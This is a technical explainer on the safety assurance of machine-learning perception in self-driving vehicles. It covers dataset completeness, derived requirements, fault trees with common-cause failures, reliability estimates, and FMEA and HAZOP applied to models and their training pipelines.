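A balanced dataset must have the same number of images for each sign in the British regulations. Warning signs for particular kinds of wildlife are too rare for this, so the team merges them into one class. This balances the numbers, but the model can no longer tell those signs apart. That hardly matters for stopping at junctions, but the vehicle team should know that the component's output has changed.

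Completeness requires the data to represent each viable combination of the six features, and 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 gives 1,728 combinations. One image of each combination for all 43 types of sign would take 74,304 images, but the complete set contains about 52,000. If every type had an equal share, there would be about 1,200 images of stop signs, of which the team sets aside a fifth for internal testing.

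Only "viable" combinations are needed, which reduces the number. Excluding sun glare in the dark leaves 1,296 combinations, and excluding it in the heaviest fog as well leaves 1,080. Even 1,080 is more than the roughly 970 stop-sign images left for training, and one image per combination would reveal almost nothing about the error rate for that combination. Hawkins found too few images with heavy rain and added synthetic ones. Counting images for each feature separately cannot show whether any image combines heavy rain, darkness and a damaged sign. The team would have to state which combinations matter, why it may leave out the others, and how many images each one needs.

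### Nine requirements from a hazard with no integrity level

The stop-sign team receives its safety requirements from the vehicle team. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip company Qualcomm had no such requirements to start from in their hands-off example, where the hazard rating led only to quality management. In their scenario, the car is on an ordinary road close to a motorway, but the software locates it on the motorway.

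They rated severity, exposure and controllability at class 2 each. At exposure class 3, the same hazard would have been ASIL A. In the analysis under ISO 21448, exposure did not enter the rating, and severity and controllability above zero were enough to require an assessment of the remaining risk. Having assumed that this risk was too high, the team required diverse sensing to confirm that the car is inside its ODD. The team refined it by considering desirable properties such as robustness, the results of safety analysis, known insufficiencies, and possible measures inside and outside the vehicle. Nine requirements followed:

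1. Combine at least GPS, camera and radar.
2. Lose less than 1 percent accuracy with GPS errors of 5 metres, moderate camera noise and light to moderate bad weather.
3. Classify the car's position as inside or outside the ODD with at least 99 percent accuracy, and make no more than one false classification in ten hours.
4. Keep accuracy within 2 percent across urban, suburban and rural areas and on wet and dry roads.
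5. Calculate a confidence score at least five times a second, and request a safe state within 100 milliseconds if it falls below 0.80.
6. Check the camera calibration and GPS every ten minutes.
7. Alert the driver and slow to 10 km/h or less if the position drifts by more than 3 metres in 30 seconds.
8. Combine the sensors at least ten times a second, and enter a degraded mode if confidence stays below 0.75 for more than 100 milliseconds.
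9. Update the map every 24 hours, or check the position against a sufficiently complete offline map.

The accuracy requirement contains two very different limits. If each confidence calculation counts as a classification, there are 180,000 in ten hours. Over that period, 99 percent accuracy allows 1,800 errors, while the other limit allows one. A detector that meets the stricter limit also exceeds 99 percent accuracy, so the 99 percent figure has no effect. A test team that used only that figure could accept 1,800 errors where the full requirement allows one.

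The two limits allow the same number of errors only if a "classification" happens about 100 times in ten hours, or once every six minutes. It could be one decision for each stretch of road. Alternatively, the 99 percent could apply to individual calculations and the limit of one error to the final decision to offer hands-off driving. The team would then have to show that the software filters out almost all the errors in individual calculations, which again depends on whether those errors occur together.

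Accuracy also counts both kinds of error equally, but only a false "inside" report creates the hazard. If a car spends 99 percent of its time inside its ODD, software that always reports "inside" is 99 percent accurate but wrong whenever the car is outside. The requirement should therefore limit how often the software reports "inside" when the car is outside the ODD.

The figures are not yet tied to an acceptable risk either. Abbaspour and colleagues give an example criterion for the vehicle of one undesired event, such as a collision or an unsafe exit from the ODD, per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, one false classification in ten hours is one per thousand kilometres. To meet this criterion, the driver and the other safeguards would have to prevent harm in 999 of 1,000 cases, and none of the nine requirements establishes that they do. The team proposes comparing test results with the criterion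 and tightening the requirements if necessary, for instance by raising the confidence threshold from 0.80 to 0.85.

A derived requirement can also create a new hazard. Slowing to 10 km/h when the position drifts may be sensible on an empty side road, but on a motorway the car behind may not be able to stop. Abbaspour and colleagues present the list as a proof of concept. Engineers would have to repeat the hazard analysis with requirements like this one included before implementing them.

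### When no component detects the sign

A tester can compare the outputs of the sign detector and the ODD detector with the truth, but a system trained end to end may have no such output. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses "end to end" for systems in which developers optimise the whole path from driving inputs to a driving action or planned route. It adds that such systems can still have internal structure, which determines where engineers can place requirements. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes modular systems, whose developers train separate modules jointly but keep explicit interfaces between them, from monolithic ones, in which a single model does everything.

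In a modular system, engineers can still assign a requirement to the perception module. Kou and colleagues do this for a highway driving function and extend their analysis to the development process. They find, for example, that the perception module may not be trained well enough to detect small obstacles such as debris. They trace this to too few examples, poor labels and a network that is badly suited to small moving objects. They therefore require a dedicated dataset, labelling standards and a different network design. To address errors in predicting lane changes, they also require a change to the loss function, the measure of error that training is designed to minimise. A reviewer can check whether the team has done these things. But the requirements set no permitted miss rate for debris, so meeting them would not show that the module detects enough of it.

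In a monolithic system, where a single network performs all the driving tasks, requirements apply to the whole vehicle's behaviour and to the data. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, apply their framework to such a system from the British company Wayve, which employs one of them. At the top level, their evidence is a set of documented requirements for the ODD, the vehicle's behaviour and the customer's needs. The team refines these requirements, checks them for consistency and completeness, among other things, and scores the dataset against the ODD. The case study shows what the requirements apply to, but it gives no numerical limit for a driving behaviour and no result showing that the system met one.

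The stop-sign requirement could become a limit on the share of approaches in which the car fails to stop before the line. Testers would then measure the outcome that matters, which would avoid the problem of correlated frames, but testing would be slower and less informative. At 50 km/h and ten frames a second, an approach from 80 metres provides nearly 60 frames for testing a detector, but only one pass or failure for the vehicle. If the car fails to stop, testers cannot tell from the result whether the network missed the sign or responded to it wrongly. Salay and colleagues advise against end-to-end systems because of this drawback.

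Engineers can also place requirements on components around the network. *HySAFE-AI* (Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues, 2025), a study from the chip company NVIDIA, adds a monitor that looks for unfamiliar inputs and uncertain predictions, and an evaluator that checks planned routes against rules and the laws of physics. A third component selects the route with the highest confidence among those that pass both checks. Each component has a defined task and an output that engineers can test. For example, engineers could require the evaluator to reject every 90-degree turn at motorway speed.

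Even with such checks, the system needs to detect the sign. A smooth drive straight through a stop sign is physically possible, and a network that has missed the sign may show no uncertainty. To reject that route, the evaluator needs a map or a separate detector that shows the sign. The limits on missed signs, false signs and position would then apply to that map or detector.

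## How does a fault tree show what an AI component must achieve?

A map or a second sensor changes how good a detector has to be. If a car has both a camera and a radar, the camera's detector may miss some pedestrians as long as the radar finds them. Engineers can use fault tree analysis (FTA), which traces an unwanted event back to its causes, to calculate how many the camera's detector may miss.

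Fault tree analysis is much older than deep learning, and engineers have not always trusted its numbers. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave such a low probability of mission success that NASA avoided quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986. The nuclear industry adopted it after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

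### Drawing the tree

The event at the top of the tree is usually the violation of a safety requirement. In the illustrative example used here, a car does not brake in time for a pedestrian in its path. The analyst writes the immediate causes underneath and joins them with a gate, either an OR gate if any one of the causes is enough or an AND gate if all of them have to occur together. The analyst then breaks down each cause the same way until reaching basic events, which have no further causes in the tree.

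- The car does not brake in time for a pedestrian (OR)
  - Neither sensor reports the pedestrian (AND)
    - The camera detector misses the pedestrian
    - The radar misses the pedestrian
  - The planning software discards a correct report
  - The brakes do not respond

*Planning for Mistakes* (Kaestner and Vasilescu, 2025), a university lecture, advises finding the causes by looking for specifications that a component could violate and assumptions about its surroundings that could be false. For a lane-keeping function, one specification is that the detector identifies the markings correctly, and one assumption is that the driver responds to a warning. The lecture adds that an analyst can always break an event down further, so the level of detail is a choice. Guidance from the German car industry's association, *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (VDA, 2025), recommends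 stopping when more detail would bring no new insight.

A cut set is a set of basic events that together are sufficient to cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any event would make it insufficient. The example has three minimal cut sets: a camera miss together with a radar miss, a discarded report alone, and a brake failure alone. Analysts look first at cut sets with only one event, because that event can cause the top event by itself.

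If the events are independent, meaning that one makes the other neither more nor less likely, the probabilities follow from two formulas:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

P(A or B) = 1 − (1 − P(A)) × (1 − P(B))

When the input probabilities are small, the probability for an OR gate is close to their sum, so analysts often estimate the probability of the top event by adding the probabilities of the minimal cut sets. If A and B are not independent, the formula for the AND gate becomes P(A) × P(B given A), and the analyst needs to know how often B occurs when A has occurred.

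### One cause that defeats both sensors

Suppose the camera detector misses the pedestrian in 1 of 100 encounters and the radar in 1 of 1,000. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the pedestrian in 1 of 100,000 encounters (0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001).

Now suppose that 5 percent of the radar's misses happen because a lorry has covered the front of the car with dirty spray, which blinds the camera too. Spray is then a common cause. PTC's *Common Cause Analysis*, a help page for reliability software, explains how to add one to a tree: the analyst replaces each affected basic event with an OR gate whose inputs are the component's own failure and the common cause. With C and R for the sensors' own misses and S for the spray, the AND gate becomes

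(C or S) and (R or S) = (C and R) or S

The spray is now a minimal cut set on its own. Its probability is 0.05 × 0.001, or 5 in 100,000. The sensors' own misses coincide in slightly less than 1 in 100,000 encounters. The total is therefore about 6 in 100,000, six times the result for independent sensors.

Engineers call the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause its beta factor. Most of the total depends on this factor, which is usually harder to measure than either sensor's miss rate. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, describes root causes and coupling factors as the key attributes of such failures, and examining them can make the estimate less arbitrary. The spray is a root cause, and the coupling factor is whatever exposes both sensors to it, such as mounting them side by side on the bumper. Training data can also be a coupling factor for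 two learned detectors. If both learned from the same images and these contain hardly any wheelchair users, both may miss the same wheelchair user in perfect weather. Kaestner and Vasilescu warn that software and models are rarely truly independent.

### From the top event to a permitted miss rate

To derive a requirement, engineers run the calculation in the other direction. Suppose the developer accepts one failure to brake in 500,000 hours of driving, and a pedestrian steps into the car's path once in 100 hours. The car may then fail in 1 of 5,000 encounters. If the team reserves half of this allowance for the planning software and the brakes, both sensors may miss the pedestrian in 1 of 10,000 encounters. The camera's permitted rate of misses of its own is

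(target − probability of the common cause) ÷ the radar's own miss rate

With a beta factor of 5 percent, this is (0.0001 − 0.00005) ÷ 0.00095, or about 5.3 percent.

| Share of radar misses whose cause also defeats the camera | Both miss, if the camera misses 1 in 100 | Camera miss rate that just meets 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 in 100,000 | 10% |
| 1% | 2.0 in 100,000 | 9.1% |
| 5% | 5.9 in 100,000 | 5.3% |
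| 10% | 10.9 in 100,000 | None, because the common cause uses up the whole target |

A team that assumed independence would let the camera miss 10 percent of pedestrians. With the 5 percent beta factor, the car would then exceed its target by almost half. If the target were 2 in 100,000, retraining would not be enough, because the spray alone accounts for 5 in 100,000. The team would have to reduce the common cause to about 1 percent of the radar's misses, for example by moving the camera behind the windscreen, where the wipers can keep its view clear.

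The fault tree's permitted miss rate applies to each encounter with a pedestrian, not to each camera frame. The team can't use it as a per-frame requirement because a detector's errors can cluster on the same object across frames, as the stop-sign example showed.

Engineers can also choose how to divide the target within the tree. A better radar would allow a worse camera, and a smaller allowance for the planning software would leave more for both sensors. Engineers usually try several combinations to find the one that takes the least effort to achieve.

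### Why "the model is wrong" is an awkward basic event

Software lacks the statistically sound failure probabilities that exist for relays, so VDA recommends using fault trees for software mainly to find critical combinations of causes. A trained detector is a partial exception because testers can count how many pedestrians it misses. The analyst can put that number in the tree, but it depends on more than the detector.

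Unlike a relay, a network with fixed weights does not become less reliable through wear. It normally gives the same answer each time it receives the same image, so its miss rate depends on which images it receives, and therefore on where and when people drive the car. The next table splits the earlier averages by weather.

| Weather | Share of encounters | Camera misses | Radar misses | Both miss |
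|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 0.2% | 0.05% | 0.0001% |
| Heavy rain | 10% | 8.2% | 0.55% | 0.0451% |
| All encounters | 100% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.0046% |

Each sensor still has the same average miss rate as before, and the misses are independent within each kind of weather. Even so, both sensors miss the pedestrian in 4.6 of 100,000 encounters instead of 1. Rain is a common cause even though it does not blind either sensor completely. If the car moves to a region where 30 percent of encounters happen in heavy rain, the camera's average miss rate rises from 1 to 2.6 percent, and the joint miss rate rises from 4.6 to 13.6 in 100,000, even though the network has not changed.

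The simplest remedy is to make the condition part of the tree. The analyst replaces "the camera misses the pedestrian" with "the camera misses the pedestrian in heavy rain". Fault trees can represent this with an inhibit gate, which passes an event upwards only if a stated condition holds. The analyst multiplies the probability of rain by each sensor's miss rate in rain, does the same for dry weather, and adds the results.

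The requirement also becomes more useful. To reach a joint miss rate of 2 in 100,000 with the same radar, the camera can miss at most about 3.5 percent of pedestrians in heavy rain, compared with 8.2 percent now. Eliminating every miss in dry weather would reduce the joint miss rate only from 4.6 to 4.5 in 100,000. The data team therefore knows to collect images taken in the rain, which it could not have learned from an average limit of 1 percent.

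### Trees that include limits as well as faults

Many basic events in a conventional fault tree represent broken parts, and an analyst can easily leave out functional insufficiencies such as poor detection in rain. *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, by Zeller at Siemens, uses component fault and deficiency trees to cover both.

These build on component fault trees, in which every component has its own small tree. Failures from other components enter the tree at the bottom, and the component's own output failures leave it at the top. Connecting the small trees the way the components are connected produces a tree for the whole system, with the same information as an ordinary fault tree. Different experts can draw the trees for the camera and the brakes, and another project can reuse those trees.

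Zeller's extension adds deficiencies to the component's faults. A deficiency combines a functional insufficiency with the condition that triggers it, such as too few rainy training images together with heavy rain. He tried the method on a small rover that measures distances with ultrasonic sensors, detects pedestrians with a neural network and combines the results. He analysed two hazards, a collision and an unintended stop. A cut set can include both faults and deficiencies, such as a failed ultrasonic sensor and the network's inability to recognise a pedestrian against the low sun. Zeller reports that the minimal cut sets show where a safety measure is missing.

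He also points out that it is sometimes better to model the insufficiency and its trigger separately. This matters when failures share a cause. If an analyst includes rain in both a camera deficiency and a radar deficiency, the tree contains two apparently unrelated events, and multiplying their probabilities gives the same overly optimistic result as before. Drawing rain as a separate event connected to both sensors avoids this mistake.

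Zeller had no method for assigning probabilities to deficiencies and suggested Bayesian networks as a next step. A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows from each condition to the events it influences, and a table with the probability of each event under every combination of those conditions. The weather example is a small Bayesian network, with arrows from rain to the camera and to the radar. Unlike an ordinary fault tree, it can use separate miss rates for the camera in heavy rain and at other times, and it lets engineers reason from an observation back to its cause. When the radar misses a pedestrian, the probability of heavy rain rises from 10 to 55 percent, and the probability that the camera misses the same pedestrian rises from 1 to 4.6 percent.

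The tables are difficult to fill in. The requirement for the stop-sign detector distinguished 1,728 combinations of rain, fog, glare angle, ambient light, obscuration and damage. A Bayesian network with all six features would need a miss rate for each combination, unless the analyst could justify treating some features as independent. The engineers would have to estimate many of those rates with little or no data, so the result could look more precise than it is.

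### A target and an estimate for an underwater robot

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) connects a fault tree to an estimate of how often a learned classifier errs. Its main case is a simulated underwater robot that inspects equipment such as pipelines. The robot has to recognise six kinds of object, including a pipe, a gas tank and its docking cage, while keeping a safe distance from the equipment.

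The analysis began with a hazard and operability study, which applied the guide words "wrong value" to the data flow from object detection to path planning. The study identified misclassification as a cause of wrong values, and erratic navigation, an unsafe distance and a collision as possible consequences. One proposed measure was to set a minimum reliability for the classifier on critical objects.

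Converting the results of such a study directly into a fault tree is difficult because a deviation can have several causes and several consequences. Dong and colleagues first wrote out chains of events. One chain runs from a misclassified object through three intermediate events to the loss of a safe distance. The end of each chain became a top event, its beginning became a basic event, and the chains became branches. Engineers can then divide the probability permitted for the top event among the basic events, and adjust the shares or retrain the model until all the shares are achievable.

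The study does not assign a number to the top event, so the tree cannot produce a permitted error rate for the classifier. It describes the performance of human divers and remote operators as a promising benchmark, but says data on it is likely to be lacking and urges the industry to start collecting it. The study demonstrates how to derive the requirement, but does not establish whether the robot's classifier is reliable enough.

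The other half of the work was to estimate the classifier's actual error rate, which Dong and colleagues define as the probability that it misclassifies the next input. This probability depends on the operational profile, a description of how likely the system is to receive each possible input in use. They estimate it in four steps:

1. Divide the possible inputs into cells so small that everything in one cell should have the same correct label.
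2. Estimate from collected data how likely the next input is to fall into each cell.
3. Generate random inputs within each cell and measure the share that the model misclassifies.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its probability of use, and add up the results.

If cell i has probability Opᵢ and error rate λᵢ, the overall probability is

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

The weather table works the same way but has only two cells. Unlike an ordinary test, the method also checks slightly altered versions of the known inputs, on which neural networks often fail.

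Dong and colleagues first tried the method on points in a square, which they divided into a 250 × 250 grid of cells. Images have far too many possible cells for this approach, so they compressed the images into a few features to estimate the operational profile, then examined a sample of small regions around known images. They compared normally trained models with adversarially trained ones, which had learned from images altered to mislead them.

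| Model | Ordinary test error | Estimated probability of misclassification |
|---|---|---|
| Points in a square | 1.80% | 0.49% |
| Handwritten digits, normal training | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| Handwritten digits, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| Small photographs, normal training | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| Small photographs, adversarial training | 16.28% | 9.7% |

The fault tree would depend on which of the two columns is used. According to the estimate, the normally trained digit model would meet a requirement of at most 1 error in 1,000 inputs, but its ordinary test error is more than 20 times that limit. For the photographs, normal training gives the lower test error, but adversarial training gives a much better estimate.

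Neither column is automatically right. The ordinary test barely measures the effect of small disturbances. The estimate includes them, but it assumes that all inputs within a cell are equally likely, and real changes in light or water clarity may not resemble random changes to pixels. The estimate also needs a correct label for each cell that contains no labelled data. For the points, Dong and colleagues chose this label by a vote among the model's own predictions in the cell. If the model is consistently wrong there, the vote counts its errors as correct answers, and the estimate comes out too low. They acknowledge that relying on the vote is a strong assumption if the model performs very badly in some regions.

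Better data could allow some of these assumptions to be relaxed, and in a comparison on a medical decision model with 11 inputs, the method gave results equivalent to those of plain random sampling. For the points, the statistical upper bound is 0.4899 percent, barely above the estimate and far below the test error. But the bound does not cover the possibility that an assumption is false. An engineer who uses such a figure in a safety argument therefore has to justify the assumptions separately and explain why the ordinary test gave a worse result.

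The estimate is also limited to classification. For detection, Dong and colleagues count one image per object, taken when the object first comes into view, so that they can treat the images as independent. Position errors, late detection and losing track of an object need separate measures and basic events. The tree should include only the classification errors that matter for safety. For example, it should include labelling a red traffic light green, but not labelling a green one red, which mainly delays the car.

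### Following each cut set to a measure and a test

Engineers can also use the tree to check the finished system. For each minimal cut set, they name the measure that prevents it or makes it rare enough, find that measure in the built system, and look for evidence that it works. For the example car, the list could look like this.

| Minimal cut set | Measure in the car | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and radar each miss the pedestrian | A camera detector that meets the limit for heavy rain | Miss rates of the installed sensors in dry weather and in rain, and how often both miss the same pedestrian |
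| Spray blinds both sensors | Software that recognises spray and slows the car | Track tests with spray on the finished car |
| Planning software discards a correct report | A rule against discarding a report until the path is clear | Code review and tests with artificial reports |
| Brakes do not respond | A second brake circuit | Brake tests with one circuit switched off |

An empty cell in the middle column means the design has a gap, and one in the right column means the team is relying on a measure it has not tested. Even a full row depends on the accuracy of the documents behind it. The spray software may be in the design but switched off in the version the company ships, so someone has to check the released software. VDA recommends tracing the tree to the requirements and safety goals, and updating it whenever the software, architecture or requirements change.

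VDA also notes that the method does not define any measures. Kaestner and Vasilescu write that a measure can improve a tree by removing a basic event, or by adding one under an AND gate so that more things have to go wrong. In their example of a train that uses a camera to close its doors safely, engineers can change the design so that a failure of the vision system alone no longer traps a passenger.

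The spray software adds an event in this way, so spray now leads to the top event only if the software also fails. If the software fails in 1 of 10 such cases, the contribution from spray falls from 5 to 0.5 in 100,000, and the total for both sensors falls to about 1.4 in 100,000. This failure rate has to come from tests in the kind of spray that blinds the sensors. If the software relies on the same camera to recognise spray, it may fail in most of these cases, even if it performed well in tests with light rain.

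Completing the table does not show that the tree is complete. Kaestner and Vasilescu consider a complete tree generally impossible and advise asking people who know the field about causes the analyst has missed. For example, if nobody thought of pedestrians hidden behind a parked van, the tree contains no cut set for them, so the table has no row that could show a missing measure.

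## How does failure-mode analysis examine a model, its data and its training?

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works forwards from possible errors to their effects. For the camera's detector, analysts list the ways its output could be wrong and work out what each error would do to the car. They can use FMEA alongside analysis that works backwards from an accident, which may miss the pedestrian behind the parked van. Engineers can apply FMEA to the outputs of a trained model, or to the process of collecting and labelling data and training the model.

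### From a function to a second rating

The team keeps the analysis in a table. Each row follows one possible failure through these entries:

1. Function: what a part or a process step should do, such as report every pedestrian within 80 metres.
2. Failure mode: a way in which it can fall short, such as not reporting a pedestrian.
3. Effect: what happens to the vehicle and to people as a result.
4. Cause: why the failure could occur.
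5. Current control: what the developers already do to prevent the cause or to find the failure before release.
6. Ratings: severity of the effect, occurrence of the cause, and detection, usually from 1 to 10.
7. Action: what the team will change, with a person responsible and a deadline.
8. New ratings: the same three numbers after the change.

The detection rating expresses how likely the developers are to find the failure before release, not whether the model detects a pedestrian. Higher ratings are worse, and a 10 means that the existing checks would almost certainly miss the problem. Traditionally, the team multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, then works on the rows with the highest numbers. Some versions are simpler. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020), for instance, ranks failures only by probability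 and severity.

For software, VDA recommends analysing functions instead of individual lines of code, which also suits a neural network. VDA also has the team rate occurrence and detection again after implementing the actions, which makes the FMEA a check on the built system. Planning an action does not improve a rating, so somebody has to confirm that the change is in place and find out how well it works. Severity normally stays the same, since a better check before release does not make a collision less harmful. It can fall if the design changes, for example by making the car drive more slowly past parked vehicles.

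### When the model's output is wrong

For an object detector, the team can begin with five failure modes.

| Failure mode | Example | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | The detector does not report a pedestrian | The car does not brake |
| False object | It reports a drifting plastic bag as a pedestrian | The car brakes hard and the car behind runs into it |
| Wrong class | It reports a cyclist as a pedestrian | The car expects a slower road user and turns across the cyclist's path |
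| Wrong place | It places a pedestrian on the pavement instead of the road | The car does not slow down |
| Late result | A correct report arrives half a second late | At 50 km/h, the car travels another 7 metres before braking |

The car industry's FMEA handbook lists ways a function can fail. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems with embedded AI* proposes additions to that list and applies them to a cruise control system that reads traffic signs.

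A single FMEA row for "wrong class" would cover many errors with very different effects. In 2019, Salay, Angus and Czarnecki introduced a version of FMEA for classifiers, which the survey *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) describes as a way to identify failure modes and risk levels in perception models. In his lecture slides *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, Czarnecki explains that the analyst starts from a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true class and a column for each class the model can report. Every cell off the diagonal is a failure mode, so four classes give 12. The matrix covers every possible confusion between the classes it includes, but it misses errors involving a class the analyst left out, such as wheelchair users.

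A classifier's output can also be uncertain. It might give a probability of 55 percent for a pedestrian and 45 percent for a cyclist. An analyst could not write a separate row for every such combination, so Czarnecki groups classes into broader ones, and this output becomes "pedestrian or cyclist". He calls this an under-classification, which is correct but vague, and distinguishes it from a misclassification, such as reporting the pedestrian as a cyclist. The planning software can respond to an under-classification by allowing for either kind of vulnerable road user, but a misclassification gives it no sign that anything is wrong.

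To judge the effect of a misclassification, the analyst looks at the driving policy, the rules by which the car responds to what it perceives. Czarnecki assesses both the added risk and the lost progress. If the model misclassifies a pedestrian as part of the road, the car may drive on, which is a risk. Misclassifying a shop-window mannequin as a pedestrian may make the car stop unnecessarily, which mostly causes delay. The case study defines a hierarchy of classes, a perception module and a driving policy, then assesses deviations from that policy for safety and progress, and finally assesses the classification cases.

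Because the effects depend on the driving policy, the ratings can become outdated even if the model doesn't change. Confusing pedestrians with cyclists hardly matters while the car gives both the same wide berth. But if a later software version lets the car pass closer to cyclists, the same confusion becomes dangerous, and the team has to rate that cell again.

The matrix covers only the choice of class. For the other kinds of output, Czarnecki proposes related analyses, including one for numerical estimates such as distance and one for object detection.

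### When the process that made the model goes wrong

In an FMEA table, a row for a missed pedestrian records what the detector did wrong, but the cause is often how somebody collected or prepared the data months earlier. Manufacturers have long used process FMEA to examine each step of a production line. In *Introducing the ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues (2025) apply it to machine learning and treat the model as the product of such a line. Most of them work for Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving vehicles, and one works for the testing company TÜV Rheinland. They point out that ISO/IEC TR 5469 already recommends a process FMEA for offline training but gives little guidance on how to do one.

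They divide the work into eleven steps and list possible failures and countermeasures for each. The table gives one example per step.

| Step | Possible failure | Suggested control |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect data requests | The team asks for too little data | Define the problem clearly |
| 2. Collect data | The data come from the wrong season | Set limits on season, place and weather |
| 3. Ingest data | Camera and radar recordings are out of step | Time-stamp and synchronise them |
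| 4. Validate data | Corrupt records reach training | Check the format automatically |
| 5. Preprocess data | Missing values introduce a bias | Standardise the cleaning procedure |
| 6. Train model | The model fits its training data too closely | Test it on several different splits of the data |
| 7. Tune model | The training settings are poor | Search the settings systematically |
| 8. Analyse model | The team relies on a single score | Use several measures |
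| 9. Deploy model | The model keeps learning in service and picks up errors | Switch off learning in service |
| 10. Validate model | The test data derive from the training data | Collect an independent dataset |
| 11. Analyse feedback | Performance declines unnoticed | Monitor for changes in the data |

Schmitt and colleagues also provide a template with the steps, failure modes, causes and known controls already filled in. Users add ratings, actions and the people responsible. This saves work and gives machine-learning engineers and safety assessors a common document, but a team still has to question each entry. For example, the template lists documenting all data transformations as a control for poorly chosen input features. Good records would help engineers trace the problem afterwards, but would not improve the features.

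None of the eleven steps is devoted to labelling, although the discussion of preprocessing mentions cleaning faulty labels. At Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event*, later in 2025, a speaker described how analysts may conclude that a poorly performing model needs more training data when the data were adequate but the annotators had repeatedly made the same mistake. More images with the same mistake would not help, so a team that labels its own images should add labelling as a separate step.

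The finished model needs its own analysis and tests, because a team could follow all eleven steps and still produce a detector that misses pedestrians in the rain. The speakers also argued that a good process will yield a good model, but it only makes one more likely. According to Torc, the method does not replace the hazard analysis, because only the hazard analysis determines how strict the controls must be. The severity ratings come from the analysis of the vehicle, and the occurrence ratings come from the steps of the process.

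There is little evidence so far on how well the method works. Schmitt and colleagues describe it but leave an applied example to a later publication. At the event, Torc reported having spent several months trying it on a real model, but presented no results. So nobody knows yet whether the method finds problems that an experienced team would otherwise miss.

### A complete row for a labelling error

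Suppose a dataset must contain labels for all pedestrians who are no more than 70 percent hidden. An auditor checks 1,000 partly hidden pedestrians within that limit and finds that 150 have no label. The row could look like this, with invented numbers.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Process step and function | Labelling: mark every pedestrian who is no more than 70 percent hidden |
| Failure mode | Annotators leave partly hidden pedestrians unlabelled |
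| Effect on the model | It learns to treat partly hidden people as background |
| Effect on the vehicle | It does not brake for a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van |
| Cause | The labelling instructions have no rule for partly hidden people |
| Current control | A reviewer looks at 1 percent of the images |
| First ratings | Severity 10, occurrence 8, detection 8 |
| Action | Add a rule with example pictures, then have two people label every image independently and settle their differences |
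| Evidence | Labelling log, new audit, test with removed labels, record of the data used in training |
| New ratings | Severity 10, occurrence 4, detection 3 |

The missing labels reduce the number of examples and also cause correct detections to be penalised. During training, software compares the model's detections with the labels. If the model correctly detects an unlabelled pedestrian, the software counts this as a false alarm and adjusts the weights to make similar detections less likely.

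The same annotators probably labelled the test images, which would hide the damage. Suppose the test set also contains 1,000 partly hidden pedestrians, 150 of them unlabelled. The model finds 680 of the 850 labelled ones and only 30 of the others, who tend to be harder to see. The testers would report that it finds 80 percent of partly hidden pedestrians, when it actually finds 710 of 1,000, or 71 percent. They would also count the 30 correct detections of unlabelled pedestrians as false alarms.

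To justify the new ratings, the team has to show that it carried out the control, not just that it added a rule to the instruction sheet. The labelling log should contain two independent sets of labels for each image and a record of how the annotators resolved their disagreements. The training record should identify the dataset version, because a team could correct every label and then train the model on the old copy.

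The team also needs to know how well the control worked. In this example, the team rates occurrence 8 if more than 10 percent of the labels are missing, 6 for 3 to 10 percent, 4 for 0.5 to 3 percent and 2 for less. An auditor who took no part in the labelling checks 600 partly hidden pedestrians and finds that 6, or 1 percent, have no label. The true share could plausibly be between about 0.5 and 2.2 percent, so the team rates occurrence 4.

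To set the detection rating, the team could secretly remove 100 correct labels from one of the two sets and count how many the annotators notice are missing when they compare the sets. If they notice 90, a rating of 3 may be reasonable. Two annotators can still overlook the same person, and Czarnecki notes that some labels may need as many as six independent votes.

The risk priority number for the labelling problem falls from 640 to 120, but this doesn't show that the detector has improved. The team still has to retrain the model, test it on correctly labelled images of partly hidden pedestrians, and use the result to update the row for missed objects in the analysis of the outputs. A reference between the labelling row and that row lets a reviewer trace the problem from the labelling instructions to its effect on the car.

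### Using guide words to find the rows

The quality of an FMEA depends on its list of failure modes, which the team can draw up with the help of the guide words from a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). In a HAZOP, experts divide the system into nodes, such as a data link or a processing step, choose attributes of each node, and combine each attribute with the guide words to find possible deviations.

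*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to systems with trained components. It analyses the whole system, the model's development and the inside of the network separately. Its example is an underwater vehicle that must use a camera to find its dock.

| Level | Deviation | Consequence | Possible cause | Suggested measure |
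|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | No action on the link from camera to classifier | Erratic path | The sensor briefly sends no data | Add acoustic guidance |
| Development | Wrong label | Low accuracy | An annotator makes a mistake | Check the labels |
| Inside the network | Imprecise extraction of features | Wrong outputs | The network has too few layers | Use more layers |

Qi and colleagues call the consequences at the lower two levels latent hazards, because a wrong label can't damage anything until the vehicle acts on a wrong output. They also redefine some of the existing guide words, which come from the chemical industry, so that "less", for instance, refers to an amount of data instead of a volume of liquid. They add "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" (for data that an attacker has altered) and "incapable" (for data that nobody can label).

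In their table, Qi and colleagues propose the same measures for a clear picture of the dock that an annotator mislabels and for a picture taken in water too murky for anyone to recognise the dock. The measures are checking the labels and requiring a minimum reliability for critical objects. A second person can correct the label on the clear picture but cannot help with the murky one, for which the team would need a better camera, another sensor or a limit on where the vehicle operates.

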